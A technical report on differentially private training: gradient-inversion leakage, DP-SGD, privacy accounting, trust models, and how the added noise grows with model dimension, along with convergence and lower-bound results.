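# Noise, model dimension and update compression in differentially private learning

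## What a private update release must guarantee

Differentially private learning trains a machine-learning model on people's data while limiting what anyone can later work out about any one of them. During training, it caps how far one person's data can move the model and adds enough random noise to hide a movement of that size. Every adjustable number in the model receives noise, and modern models have millions or billions of these numbers. The total noise therefore grows with the size of the model and can make learning worse. Compressing what the training process releases may help by leaving less to cover with noise, depending on what exactly the noise has to hide.

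### Gradients and federated learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving every parameter a small step opposite in sign to its gradient entry, and repeats this many thousands of times. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples because using the whole dataset would take too long.

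Training data can be spread across many devices. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning, in which a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones, each phone computes a change to the model from its own data, and the server averages the changes. A participating device, called a client, can return a plain gradient, or it can take several training steps and return the difference between its model and the one it received. In this report, "update" covers both and means the vector released at one training step. Its dimension, d, is its number of coordinates, which equals the number of trainable parameters.

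Federated learning keeps photos and messages on the phone, but the updates the phone sends can still reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues noted that if a model has one input for each word in a vocabulary, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words the user has typed.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that an attacker who holds the model and one participant's gradient can recover whole training examples. The attacker starts from a random "dummy" image and label, computes their gradient, and keeps adjusting them until that gradient matches the real one. By then the dummy image is almost identical to the private one. On four image datasets, one of them photographs of faces, the average squared error stayed below 0.03 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), while an earlier method had errors above 0.2. The same procedure,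 run against the language model BERT, recovered sentences from a conference website nearly word for word.

Researchers have since extended such attacks to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds, and to language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) attack networks whose first layer is fully connected. When only one example in the batch activates a given neuron, dividing the gradient of that neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias gives back the example exactly. The attacker then subtracts that example's contribution from the gradient, which leaves other neurons with a single example that can be recovered in the same way. A server that only observed training recovered about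 95% of a batch of 128 ImageNet pictures from one gradient, so a batch of a hundred can't be assumed to hide its members. However, the share fell to 17.5% at 256 pictures and was under 2% on a dataset of handwritten digits even at 128, and the test network had only two layers.

Zhu and colleagues also tried some defences. Rounding the gradient to 16-bit numbers did not help. Rounding to 8-bit integers stopped the attack but cut accuracy on an image benchmark from 76.3% to 53.7%. Setting more than a fifth of the gradient's entries to zero also stopped it. Gaussian noise of variance 0.001 left the pictures recognisable, while noise of variance 0.01 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 45.3%. These measurements concern only one attack, and a defence that stops it may fail against a better one, so we want a bound that holds whatever the attacker does.

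### The definition

Differential privacy supplies such a bound by comparing two worlds, one in which a person's data went into the computation and one in which it did not. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

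No output may be much more likely with a given record in the data than without it. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all, and at ε = 1 the probabilities can differ by a factor of about 2.7. The term δ is a small amount by which the probability may exceed this limit. Together, ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values are stricter.

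δ has to be far below 1/N, where N is the number of records, as Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google. In the worst case the procedure exposes each record outright with probability δ, so the expected number of exposed records is δN, which should be much less than one. Statisticians releasing a simple average usually choose ε below 1, but deep learning practitioners customarily accept values up to 10, according to the guide.

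The strength of the guarantee at a given ε depends partly on how neighbouring datasets may differ. Under the add-or-remove definition, one dataset is the other with a record added or removed. Under replace-one, a record is replaced by an arbitrary different record. Suppose the records are numbers between −1 and 1 and the output is their sum. Removing a record shifts the sum by at most 1, while replacing a −1 with a 1 shifts it by 2. The same training run might therefore have ε = 4 under add-or-remove and roughly 8 under replace-one, so anyone comparing published values has to check which definition each one uses.

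The other choice is the protected unit, which can be a single training example or everything one person contributed. A guarantee for each sentence gives little protection to someone who typed twenty. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a case in which each user supplies up to 20 examples and the guarantee per example is ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. The implied guarantee per user has ε = 40, which makes the factor e^ε more than 10¹⁷, and δ of about 5 in a million. It is usually better to treat the person as the unit from the start, which in federated learning means bounding each client's whole update.

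### Sensitivity, and noise to match it

The amount of noise a release needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one contributor can change it. For the sum of a group's updates, this change is a vector. Two common measures of its size are the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, and the ℓ2 norm, which is its Euclidean length.

The Laplace mechanism uses the first. It adds to every coordinate an independent draw from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with scale equal to the ℓ1 sensitivity divided by ε, and it achieves δ = 0. The Gaussian mechanism uses the second. It adds an independent normal draw to every coordinate, with standard deviation

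ℓ2 sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

a classical formula that is valid for ε below 1. It cannot reach δ = 0. Learning algorithms use it anyway, because for long vectors the two measures of size come far apart. A vector of length 1 spread evenly over a million coordinates has entries of 0.001, and their absolute values add up to 1,000. Laplace noise would have to cover the 1,000.

A raw gradient has no known sensitivity bound because one unusual example can produce a very large gradient. Clipping sets a bound by scaling any vector longer than a chosen length C, the clipping norm, down to length C and leaving shorter vectors unchanged. One contributor can then change the sum by at most C under add-or-remove, or 2C under replace-one.

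### DP-SGD

Training could in principle run as usual and add noise only to the finished parameters. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) rejected this approach because nobody has a useful bound on how the final parameters of a neural network depend on one example, and noise set for the worst case would destroy the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, instead adds noise during training, and it has become the standard one.

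1. Sample. Pick each of the N contributors independently with probability q = n/N, so that n of them take part on average.
2. Compute each contributor's gradient g separately.
3. Clip. Replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
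6. Divide by n and move the parameters a small step against the result.

Private training must clip each individual's gradient before summing. Ordinary training often clips too, for stability, but it clips the average, which does not limit any individual's share. Computing separate gradients also makes private training slow. In *SoK*, a systematic review of cryptographic and private training, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) measured a slowdown of up to 200 times for a three-layer network with a naive implementation.

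From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a model has d = 1,000,000 parameters, n = 1,000 people contribute to each step, the clipping norm is C = 1 and the noise multiplier is σ = 1. Clipping shrinks a gradient of length 5 to length 1, and no one person can shift the sum of the clipped gradients by more than 1. Every coordinate of the sum receives noise with standard deviation 1, which becomes 0.001 after dividing by n.

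### Many steps, one budget

DP-SGD releases a noisy gradient at every step, perhaps thousands of times, and two properties of differential privacy make the total manageable.

Post-processing is any computation on an already private output that does not go back to the data. It cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, however an attacker analyzes the output. The parameters after each step depend on the data only through the noisy gradients, so the guarantee for those gradients also covers every intermediate model and the final one. For the same reason, discarding coordinates after adding the noise does not weaken the guarantee, but choosing which coordinates to keep by inspecting the raw gradients uses the data again and needs its own privacy protection.

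Composition rules bound the total privacy loss when the same data is used repeatedly. In the basic form, the εs and δs add up, so a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 10. That bound is safe but very pessimistic. A privacy accountant is a procedure that computes a tighter total for a particular algorithm. The one Abadi and colleagues devised tracks the distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. It uses the fact that certain summaries of this distribution add from step to step. It also accounts for sampling, since a person who was probably not included in a given step is harder to detect in it. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the accountant gave ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier composition theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run and noise. Practitioners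 have since moved to numerical accountants that are tighter still, as *Beyond Membership* (2025) describes.

The privacy gained from random sampling depends on the training code sampling the way the analysis assumes. Abadi and colleagues noted that their analysis assumes independent draws, whereas efficient code usually shuffles the data and divides it into batches.

An accountant for DP-SGD computes ε from the noise multiplier, the sampling rate, the number of steps and δ, but not the model's dimension. A model with a thousand parameters and one with a billion therefore get the same ε from the same settings, and the dimension affects only how much the noise degrades training.

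### Who adds the noise

A guarantee also depends on who sees the data before the noise goes on. There are three usual arrangements.

In central differential privacy, a trusted server collects the raw contributions, runs the steps above and releases the result. This protects contributors from everyone who sees the model, but not from the server's operator or someone who breaks into the server.

Distributed differential privacy removes most of the need for that trust. Each client adds a small share of the noise to its own clipped update, and secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets the server see only the sum. In the common version, described by Capano and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so all the masks cancel when the server adds the messages together. The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a fixed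 value, so clients must first round their updates. In the example, each of the 1,000 clients would add noise with standard deviation 1/√1000, or about 0.03 per coordinate, and the sum would carry the same noise as in the central case. That share is far too small to protect a client by itself, so each client relies on both the masking and the other clients' noise. Masking alone is not enough either, because the exact sum can still reveal whether a particular person took part.

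Local differential privacy does not require trusting the server. Each client adds enough noise to protect its own message, and the definition compares any two messages that client might have sent, however different. The drawback is that the total noise is large. If each of the 1,000 clients added noise with standard deviation 1, the noise on the sum would have a standard deviation of about 32. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) notes that Google, Apple and Microsoft have used the local model to collect usage statistics, but Capano and colleagues report that Google's system failed to detect a signal common to a million users despite billions of reports.

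Google used to train models for its Android keyboard with secure aggregation and distributed noise. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. Phones upload encrypted training data, and only a published program running inside sealed hardware on the server can decrypt it. That program carries out the central recipe. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model trained this way matched the production model on typing speed and corrections with a third of the privacy budget, measured on a different scale from ε. The guarantee now depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current sealed processors have known weaknesses.

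### Three ways to compress an update

Sparsification keeps only some of the update's coordinates and sets the others to zero. Projection maps the update into a space with fewer dimensions, usually adds the noise there, and maps the result back. Quantisation keeps every coordinate but sends each one with fewer bits.

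## Calculating the noise, and why its total grows with dimension

A privacy accountant can compute ε for DP-SGD without using d because the noise only has to hide one contributor at a time, and one contributor moves the sum in only one direction. That direction can't be known in advance, so the algorithm adds noise in all d dimensions, and the total noise grows with d.

### Why the privacy loss does not depend on dimension

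Suppose an attacker knows every clipped gradient in a step except one person's, and wants to find out whether that person took part. Call the sum of the known gradients s and the person's clipped gradient u, which has length at most C. The attacker sees either s + z or s + u + z, where z is the noise.

The noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation, σC, in every coordinate, so rotating the axes does not change its distribution. We can therefore rotate them until the first axis points along u, and the two possible sums then differ only in their first coordinate. The other 999,999 coordinates of the example have the same distribution whether or not the person took part, and their noise is independent of the noise on the first, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker has to decide whether the first coordinate came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on C, both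 with standard deviation σC. In their privacy proof, Abadi and colleagues likewise reduce the release of a whole gradient to "a one-dimensional problem".

The algebra leads to the same place. If the person did take part, the privacy loss is

(2 z·u + ‖u‖²) / (2σ²C²).

The privacy loss depends on the noise only through z·u, the noise's component along u. When u has the full length C, the loss follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) gives the general version, in which the mean is the squared distance between the two true outputs divided by twice the noise variance, and the variance is twice the mean. The formulas for the mean and variance do not contain d. With σ = 1, as in the example, a single step has ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ before any benefit from random sampling, and the value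 would be the same for a model with one parameter.

### Why every direction needs noise

Suppose the algorithm added no noise to one coordinate, such as a weight that only a rare word affects. Anyone whose text contained that word would change the coordinate, and the attacker could read the change exactly. Adding noise only along each contributor's own direction would also fail, because that direction depends on private data and the pattern of the noise would reveal it. A direction can go without noise only if no contributor can push the sum that way, and compression tries to use this exception.

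Each of the d coordinates of the sum receives independent noise with variance σ²C². These variances add up to dσ²C², which is the expected squared length of the noise vector, so its length is about σC√d. For large d, the length varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σC regardless of the model's size. In the example, the noise on the sum has a length of about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

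Dividing by n gives the noise on the averaged update:

- on each coordinate, v = σC/n;
- in total length, v√d = σC√d/n.

In the example, v is 1 × 1/1,000 = 0.001, and the noise length is 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. The averaged update cannot be longer than C = 1, and it reaches that length only if all 1,000 contributors have gradients of at least length 1 pointing the same way. Real contributors' gradients point in different directions, and if those directions were completely random, the average would have a length of about 0.03. The noise is therefore at least as long as the update, and probably several times longer in practice. Training can still make progress because the noise has a component of only about 0.001 along the update's own direction.

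The noise energy, dv², grows in proportion to d. In *Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared the length of the noise with that of the gradient for image networks of 20 to 110 layers, with the noise set for ε = 5 after 90 passes through the data. They concluded that the noise overwhelms the gradient as the model gets larger.

Since the largest possible averaged update has length C, the ratio of noise length to that maximum is σ√d/n. The clipping norm C cancels out. Lowering C from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the noise tenfold, but it also shrinks the update tenfold if the raw gradients are longer than 1. Lowering C helps only if it was larger than most gradients. Keeping this ratio at 1 while d grows from a million to a billion takes about 32 times as many contributors per step, or about 32,000 people.

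### More contributors

With ten times as many contributors per step (n = 10,000), the noise on each coordinate falls to 0.0001 and the noise length to 0.1. This assumes σ stays at 1, which gives the same ε only if the dataset size N also grows tenfold. If N stays fixed, each person is ten times as likely to take part in a step, so sampling protects their privacy less and σ has to rise to keep ε the same.

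Abadi and colleagues prove that DP-SGD meets its privacy target when σ is at least a constant times q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε, where T is the number of steps and q = n/N, provided ε is not too large. This gives a rough idea of how fast σ rises with the batch size n. If T is fixed, σ rises in proportion to n, and the noise on the average gradient does not fall. Engineers more often fix the number of passes through the data, so a larger n means fewer steps. Then σ rises with √n, and the noise on the average falls with 1/√n. At noise multipliers near 1, the theorem is only a loose guide, and larger batches can reduce the noise more than it suggests.

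So σ alone is a poor measure of how much noise a model has to learn through. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use v instead, with C set to 1, and call it the noise-batch ratio. They trained language models at 18 different values of v, all with a batch size of 1,024, then used a privacy accountant to find which combinations of ε, batch size, dataset size and number of steps would produce each value. Their models ranged from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, so at equal v the noise vector in the largest was about 13 times as long as in the smallest.

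### Less trust in the server

Under local differential privacy, every client in the example adds noise with standard deviation 1, so the noise on each coordinate of the sum has standard deviation √1,000, or about 32. For the average, v is about 0.032 and the noise length is about 32, while the update's length is at most 1.

Strictly, that is too little noise for a like-for-like comparison. The local definition compares any two possible messages, and two vectors of length C pointing in opposite directions are 2C apart. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) accordingly uses a sensitivity of 2ρ for vectors of length at most ρ. Calibrating the noise to 2C would double its length to about 63. A trusted server using the replace-one definition would also have to double its noise, so the gap between the two arrangements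 would remain a factor of √n.

With local noise of standard deviation 1, the example would need a million contributors per step instead of a thousand to bring the noise length back to 1. Distributed differential privacy needs only a thousand, because the clients' small shares of noise add up to the noise of the central case, and the average again has a noise length of 1.

### How the scaling changes with the bound

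Total noise grows with √d when the algorithm limits the Euclidean length of each contribution. Other limits can make it grow faster.

Suppose the algorithm clips each coordinate separately to the range from −c to c. A gradient with every coordinate at its limit has length c√d, so the sensitivity grows with √d. Each coordinate needs noise of σc√d, and the total is σcd. With c = 1 in the example, the averaged noise would have a length of 1,000 instead of 1. Choosing c = 0.001 brings the sensitivity back to 1, but it would shrink a gradient of length 1 with only one nonzero coordinate to length 0.001.

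Abadi and colleagues allow each layer of a network to have its own clipping threshold, provided the privacy accounting adds up the loss across layers. With 100 layers and a threshold of 1 for each, one person could change the whole sum by √100 = 10, so every coordinate would need ten times as much noise as with a single threshold of 1 for the whole gradient.

#### Laplace noise

With δ = 0, Laplace noise must be scaled to the ℓ1 norm, which can reach C√d for a vector of length C. Each coordinate therefore needs noise of scale C√d/ε, and the whole noise vector has a length of about √2·Cd/ε, which is proportional to d. *Approximate Differential Privacy of the ℓ2 Mechanism* (Joseph, Kulesza and Yu, 2025) derives squared lengths of 2d²/ε² for Laplace noise and dσ² for Gaussian noise when the sensitivity is 1. At ε = 4.4, the value for one step of the example, Laplace noise added to the average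 would have a length of about 320, compared with 1 for the Gaussian noise.

Most of this penalty comes from requiring δ = 0, not from the Laplace distribution. Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Count on Your Elders*, treat the release of a vector as d separate releases, one per coordinate, each with a privacy loss of at most the change in that coordinate divided by the noise scale. With δ = 0, the guarantee must cover the case where all these losses take their worst values at once, so they add up to the ℓ1 norm of the change over the scale. A small δ lets us ignore such rare cases. Independent losses partly cancel, so their total depends on the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the Euclidean length of the change over the scale, and the factor √d disappears. In the example, at ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the scale needed on each coordinate of the sum drops from about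 1,000 to about 5. With a small δ and small ε, Laplace noise has about twice the variance of the Gaussian noise that gives the same guarantee.

Joseph and colleagues tested another shape of noise, whose density falls off exponentially with Euclidean distance from the true answer. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it had lower error than both Laplace and Gaussian noise in every dimension they tested above one. Its advantage over the better of the two peaked at 50% for d = 7 and shrank to 5% by d = 100. At the dimension of a neural network, noise of this shape offers almost no improvement.

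#### Lap2

Until recently, DP-SGD with Laplace noise normally used ℓ1-norm clipping, which can shrink gradients severely in high dimensions. In the example, clipping the ℓ1 norm to 1 would shrink an evenly spread gradient from length 1 to length 0.001. In *LAP2*, Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a way to use ordinary length clipping with Laplace noise.

Mohammady and colleagues' accountant bounds the privacy loss of each coordinate and adds up the bounds. The total depends on how a gradient's length is spread over the coordinates, which is private, so they replace the gradient with a worst-case list of sizes whose i-th entry is C(√i − √(i−1)). The first k entries add up to C√k, which is the most that any k coordinates of a vector of length C can add up to. A result from majorisation theory, which compares how unevenly lists of numbers are spread, then guarantees that no clipped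 gradient has a larger total loss than the list.

Treated as a vector, the list is longer than any gradient it stands in for. Its squared length is roughly C²(1 + ¼ ln d), or about 4.5C² for a million parameters, so the privacy accounting treats one contributor as able to move the sum roughly 2.1 times as far as is really possible. This factor is much smaller than 1,000, but it grows with the model. Mohammady and colleagues acknowledge that summing over millions of coordinates inflates the bound, and recommend the method for small and medium-sized networks.

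Their results do not fit that advice well. A small image network trained on handwritten digits at ε = 0.88 reached 93.3% accuracy with Lap2, 96.1% with Gaussian noise and 16.4% with ℓ1-clipped Laplace noise. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of film reviews at ε = 0.54, it reached 87.9% with Lap2 and 87.2% with Gaussian noise. On a question-answering task at a similar ε, the same model got 60.9% with Lap2 and 80.4% with Gaussian noise. Lap2 makes Laplace noise usable for large models, but we don't see a consistent reason in these figures to prefer it to Gaussian noise. The total noise also still grows with √d, because Lap2 adds noise to all d coordinates.

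### The formula against measured noise

Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured gradient and noise lengths while training an image classifier, so we can check the formula against their measurements. They trained WRN-16-4, a 16-layer "wide" residual network, on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. They used C = 1, ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, kept the number of passes through the data fixed, and averaged the measurements over the first pass.

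The standard WRN-16-4 has 2,748,890 parameters, counted layer by layer, and the square root of that number is about 1,658. Multiplying the square root by σ and dividing by the batch size gives the predicted noise length.

| Batch size | σ | Predicted noise length | Measured noise length | Reported signal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.88 | 5.70 | 5.71 | 0.33 |
| 512 | 1.08 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.34 |
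| 1,024 | 1.38 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0.57 |
| 2,048 | 1.83 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 2.49 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.76 |

The prediction agrees with the measurement to within 0.01 in every row. Close agreement is expected, because a computer generated the noise to this specification. It still confirms the parameter count, and that neither the pictures nor the stage of training affects the noise.

Shanmugam and colleagues define the signal as the average of the clipped gradients. With C = 1 that average cannot be longer than 1, yet they report 1.76 at the largest batch size, probably because they measured the gradient before clipping. If so, their signal-to-noise ratio of 1.75 at that batch size is too high, and the true ratio was at most about 1. At a batch size of 256, where the signal was 0.33, the noise was about 17 times as long as the gradient.

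In the table, the batch grew 16-fold at a fixed ε while σ rose by a factor of 2.8, so the noise length fell by a factor of about 5.7. That is better than the factor of 4 that the theorem of Abadi and colleagues suggests for a fixed number of passes, but well short of 16. The accuracy of ordinary DP-SGD stayed between 37% and 40%, though the larger batches also meant fewer training steps.

Shanmugam and colleagues repeated the measurements on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. The noise multipliers were identical, and the noise vector was almost the same length, since 90 more classes add only about 23,000 parameters. The gradients were much weaker, and even at a batch size of 4,096 the reported signal was only a fifth as long as the noise.

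## How the noise slows learning, and how much is unavoidable

Noise that is longer than the update slows training because the algorithm has to take smaller steps, but it does not stop training.

### Progress from one noisy step

A loss is smooth if its gradient changes gradually: moving the parameters a distance r changes the gradient by a vector of length at most Lr. The number L, the smoothness constant, limits how sharply the loss can curve in any direction. If F(w) is the loss at parameters w and g is its gradient there, then any move m satisfies

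F(w + m) ≤ F(w) + g·m + (L/2)‖m‖².

The term g·m is the change that the slope alone predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can add to it.

A private step moves the parameters by m = −η(g + z), where η is the step size and z is the noise on the averaged update. (This leaves out clipping and the random choice of contributors, which add errors of their own.) After substitution, the noise appears in products with g and in its own squared length. The products average to zero because z has mean zero and does not depend on g, so the noise does not bias the step. The squared length averages to the noise energy, dv². Writing S for the squared length of g, the expected loss after the step is at most

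F(w) − ηS + (Lη²/2)(S + dv²).

The gain grows with η and the penalty grows with η², so a small enough step always helps on average. The best step size is S/(L(S + dv²)), which guarantees expected progress of

S² / (2L(S + dv²)).

Without noise, the best step size would be 1/L and the progress S/(2L). The noise therefore multiplies both by S/(S + dv²). In the example, dv² is 1. If every contributor's clipped gradient had length 1 and pointed the same way, S would also be 1 and half of the progress would remain. If the true update has length 0.1, S is 0.01 and about 1% remains. By the same formula, about 1/300 of the progress remains at the smallest batch size in the CIFAR-10 runs of Shanmugam and colleagues.

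When the noise energy is much larger than S, the guaranteed progress is close to S²/(2Ldv²). Doubling d then halves this progress, and doubling the number of contributors at the same σ quadruples it.

### Curvature along the noise

The calculation above assumes the worst case, in which the loss has its maximum curvature L along all d axes. But noise does harm only along directions where the loss curves. Along a flat direction, it moves the parameters without changing the loss.

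For a quadratic loss, we can replace the bound with an exact figure. The noise in one step raises the expected loss by (η²v²/2) times the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The trace is the sum of the curvatures along the d axes, and it equals dL only if the curvature is L in every direction.

Suppose the loss in the example has curvature L in 100 directions and none in the other 999,900. The gradient then lies within the 100 curved directions, and the noise energy in those directions is 100 × 0.001² = 0.0001. The best progress becomes S²/(2L(S + 0.0001)). With S = 0.01, about 99% of the noise-free progress remains, compared with 1% under the general bound. Adding a billion flat parameters would not change this result.

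However, the other directions have to be very flat. If each had a curvature of only L/10,000, together they would add almost 100L to the trace and double the harm. The noise therefore harms a larger model more if the extra parameters add to the total curvature, and the parameter count alone does not determine whether they do.

### Error after a whole training run

Taking more steps to make up for smaller ones also increases the noise in each step, because the steps share one privacy budget. For a run of T steps, the theorem of Abadi and colleagues gives per-coordinate noise v proportional to C√(T ln(1/δ))/(Nε), so running four times as many steps doubles the noise in each.

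#### Convex losses

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Logistic regression has a convex loss, and neural networks generally do not. For convex losses, the standard analysis of SGD bounds the excess loss, meaning the final loss minus the lowest possible one, by roughly DG/√T. Here D is the distance the parameters may have to travel, and G² is the average squared length of a noisy gradient, at most C² + dv². More steps shrink the part of the bound that comes from C. The part that comes from the noise is D√d·v/√T, and since v itself grows with √T, the number of steps cancels out. What remains, up to a constant, is

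DC√(d ln(1/δ)) / (Nε).

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved the rate √d/(Nε), up to logarithmic factors, in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014). Their algorithm takes about N² steps, each using one randomly chosen record. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1, the rate is 0.01 for a dataset of 100,000 people and 0.0001 for 10 million. If the loss also curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the rate improves to its square, d/(N²ε²).

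#### Non-convex losses

Finding the lowest point of a general non-convex loss is computationally intractable, so theorists usually bound the length of the gradient where training ends. With a step size of 1/L, adding up the descent bound over T steps shows that the average value of S is at most 2LΔ/T + dv², where Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. More steps shrink the first term but enlarge the noise term. The two balance when T is around Nε/√(d ln(1/δ)), and the gradient then has a length of about

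(d ln(1/δ))^(1/4) / √(Nε).

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Smooth Non-Convex Loss Functions* (Wang and Xu, 2019) gives this rate and extends it from smooth losses to losses with a non-smooth penalty term. Its algorithm returns the model from a randomly chosen step, because finding the model with the smallest gradient would require looking at the private data again, which would break the privacy guarantee.

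Later algorithms have better bounds. *Momentum Aggregation for Private Non-convex ERM* (2022) reached (√d/(Nε))^(2/3), leaving out logarithms. *How to Make the Gradients Small Privately* (Lowy, Ullman and Wright, 2024) spends half the privacy budget finding a point with low loss, then starts a second private algorithm there. The second algorithm's error shrinks as its starting loss gets closer to the minimum, and the combination reaches a bound of d^(1/6)·√d/(Nε). The table compares the bounds for N = 10 million and ε = 1, without constants or logarithms, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

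| Bound on gradient length | d = 1 million | d = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Xu | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| *Momentum Aggregation for Private Non-convex ERM* | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Lowy and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm, √d/(Nε) | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The warm start helps only when d is below Nε, so it does worse than the older method in the last column. Even at a million parameters, the best algorithm here is a factor of 10 from the lower bound.

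A small gradient does not in general guarantee a good solution, since the gradient also vanishes at poor local minima, as Wang, Chen and Xu (2019) point out in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Non-convex Loss Functions*. For losses that satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, however, a small gradient implies a loss close to the minimum. Lowy and colleagues reach the optimal √d/(Nε) for this class, and they cite work showing that neural networks with more parameters than they need often satisfy the condition.

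### Tracing a participant

For convex losses in general, no private algorithm can avoid the √d in these rates. Bassily and colleagues proved this by showing that a learning algorithm can be used to estimate an average. In their hard case, each record x is a list of d entries, all either +1/√d or −1/√d. The parameters w must stay within a ball of radius 1, and the loss on a record is −w·x. The best w points along the average of the records, so any algorithm that finds a good w also reveals the direction of that average. The rest of the proof shows that a private algorithm cannot release an average accurately unless many people contribute.

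Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2018), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved their lower bounds using fingerprinting codes, a tool from copyright protection. A publisher hides a different codeword, a string of bits, in each customer's copy of a film. Several customers may combine their copies into a pirate copy, but wherever their codewords all have the same bit, the pirate copy must have that bit too. A fingerprinting code is a set of codewords with a tracing procedure that lets the publisher identify at least one pirate from the pirate copy while almost never accusing an innocent customer.

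Suppose each person's database record is a codeword, and an algorithm publishes the average of every column to within 1/3. If all participants have a 1 in a column, the published average is at least 2/3, which rounds to 1. If all have a 0, it rounds to 0. The rounded answers therefore make a valid pirate copy, from which the tracing procedure identifies one of the n participants. At least one person must be identified with a probability of about 1/n or more. Replacing that person's record would reduce this probability to almost zero. Differential privacy with a small δ rules out such a large change, so the algorithm cannot be private.

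The attack's codewords must be long enough for the tracing procedure to tell participants from outsiders. The procedure scores each person by how closely their codeword matches the published answers. Accurate answers have to follow the data, so the participants' scores add up to a total proportional to d, or about d/n each. An outsider's score is a sum of d chance agreements and disagreements, with a typical size of √d. By a rough count, the procedure can tell the two apart once d/n is well above √d, which means d is well above n². Tardos constructed codes that achieve this length up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm that is both private and accurate therefore needs data from at least about √d people. For a million coordinates that is about 1,000 people, the number at which the noise in the example is exactly as long as the longest possible update.

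Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, added the dependence on δ. To publish d averages of ±1 values with a typical error of α, a private algorithm needs at least a constant times

√(d·log(1/δ)) / (αε)

people, or √(d·log(1/δ))/ε at a fixed accuracy. The theorem covers α up to 1/10 and values of δ that are well below 1/n but not exponentially small. Steinke and Ullman's proof gives the algorithm about log(1/δ)/ε copies of every record. A guarantee for one record implies a weaker guarantee for a group of that size, which is still strong enough to rule out tracing. The attack then limits the number of distinct people, and the copies multiply the total that the algorithm needs. With d = 1,000,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is about 3,400, and lowering δ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises it by a factor of 1.4.

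Adding independent noise to every coordinate, as DP-SGD does in each step, meets this requirement to within a constant factor. When every answer has to be accurate, not only the typical one, a method by Steinke and Ullman does better by a factor of roughly √(log d / log log d), or about 2 for a million coordinates. It adds Gaussian noise and then privately corrects the few answers with large errors.

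### What the lower bounds assume

These theorems show that every private algorithm does badly on some dataset. The proofs use extreme datasets, in which each of the d columns carries separate information and the algorithm has to get most of the columns right. The gradients of a real model may be far more predictable.

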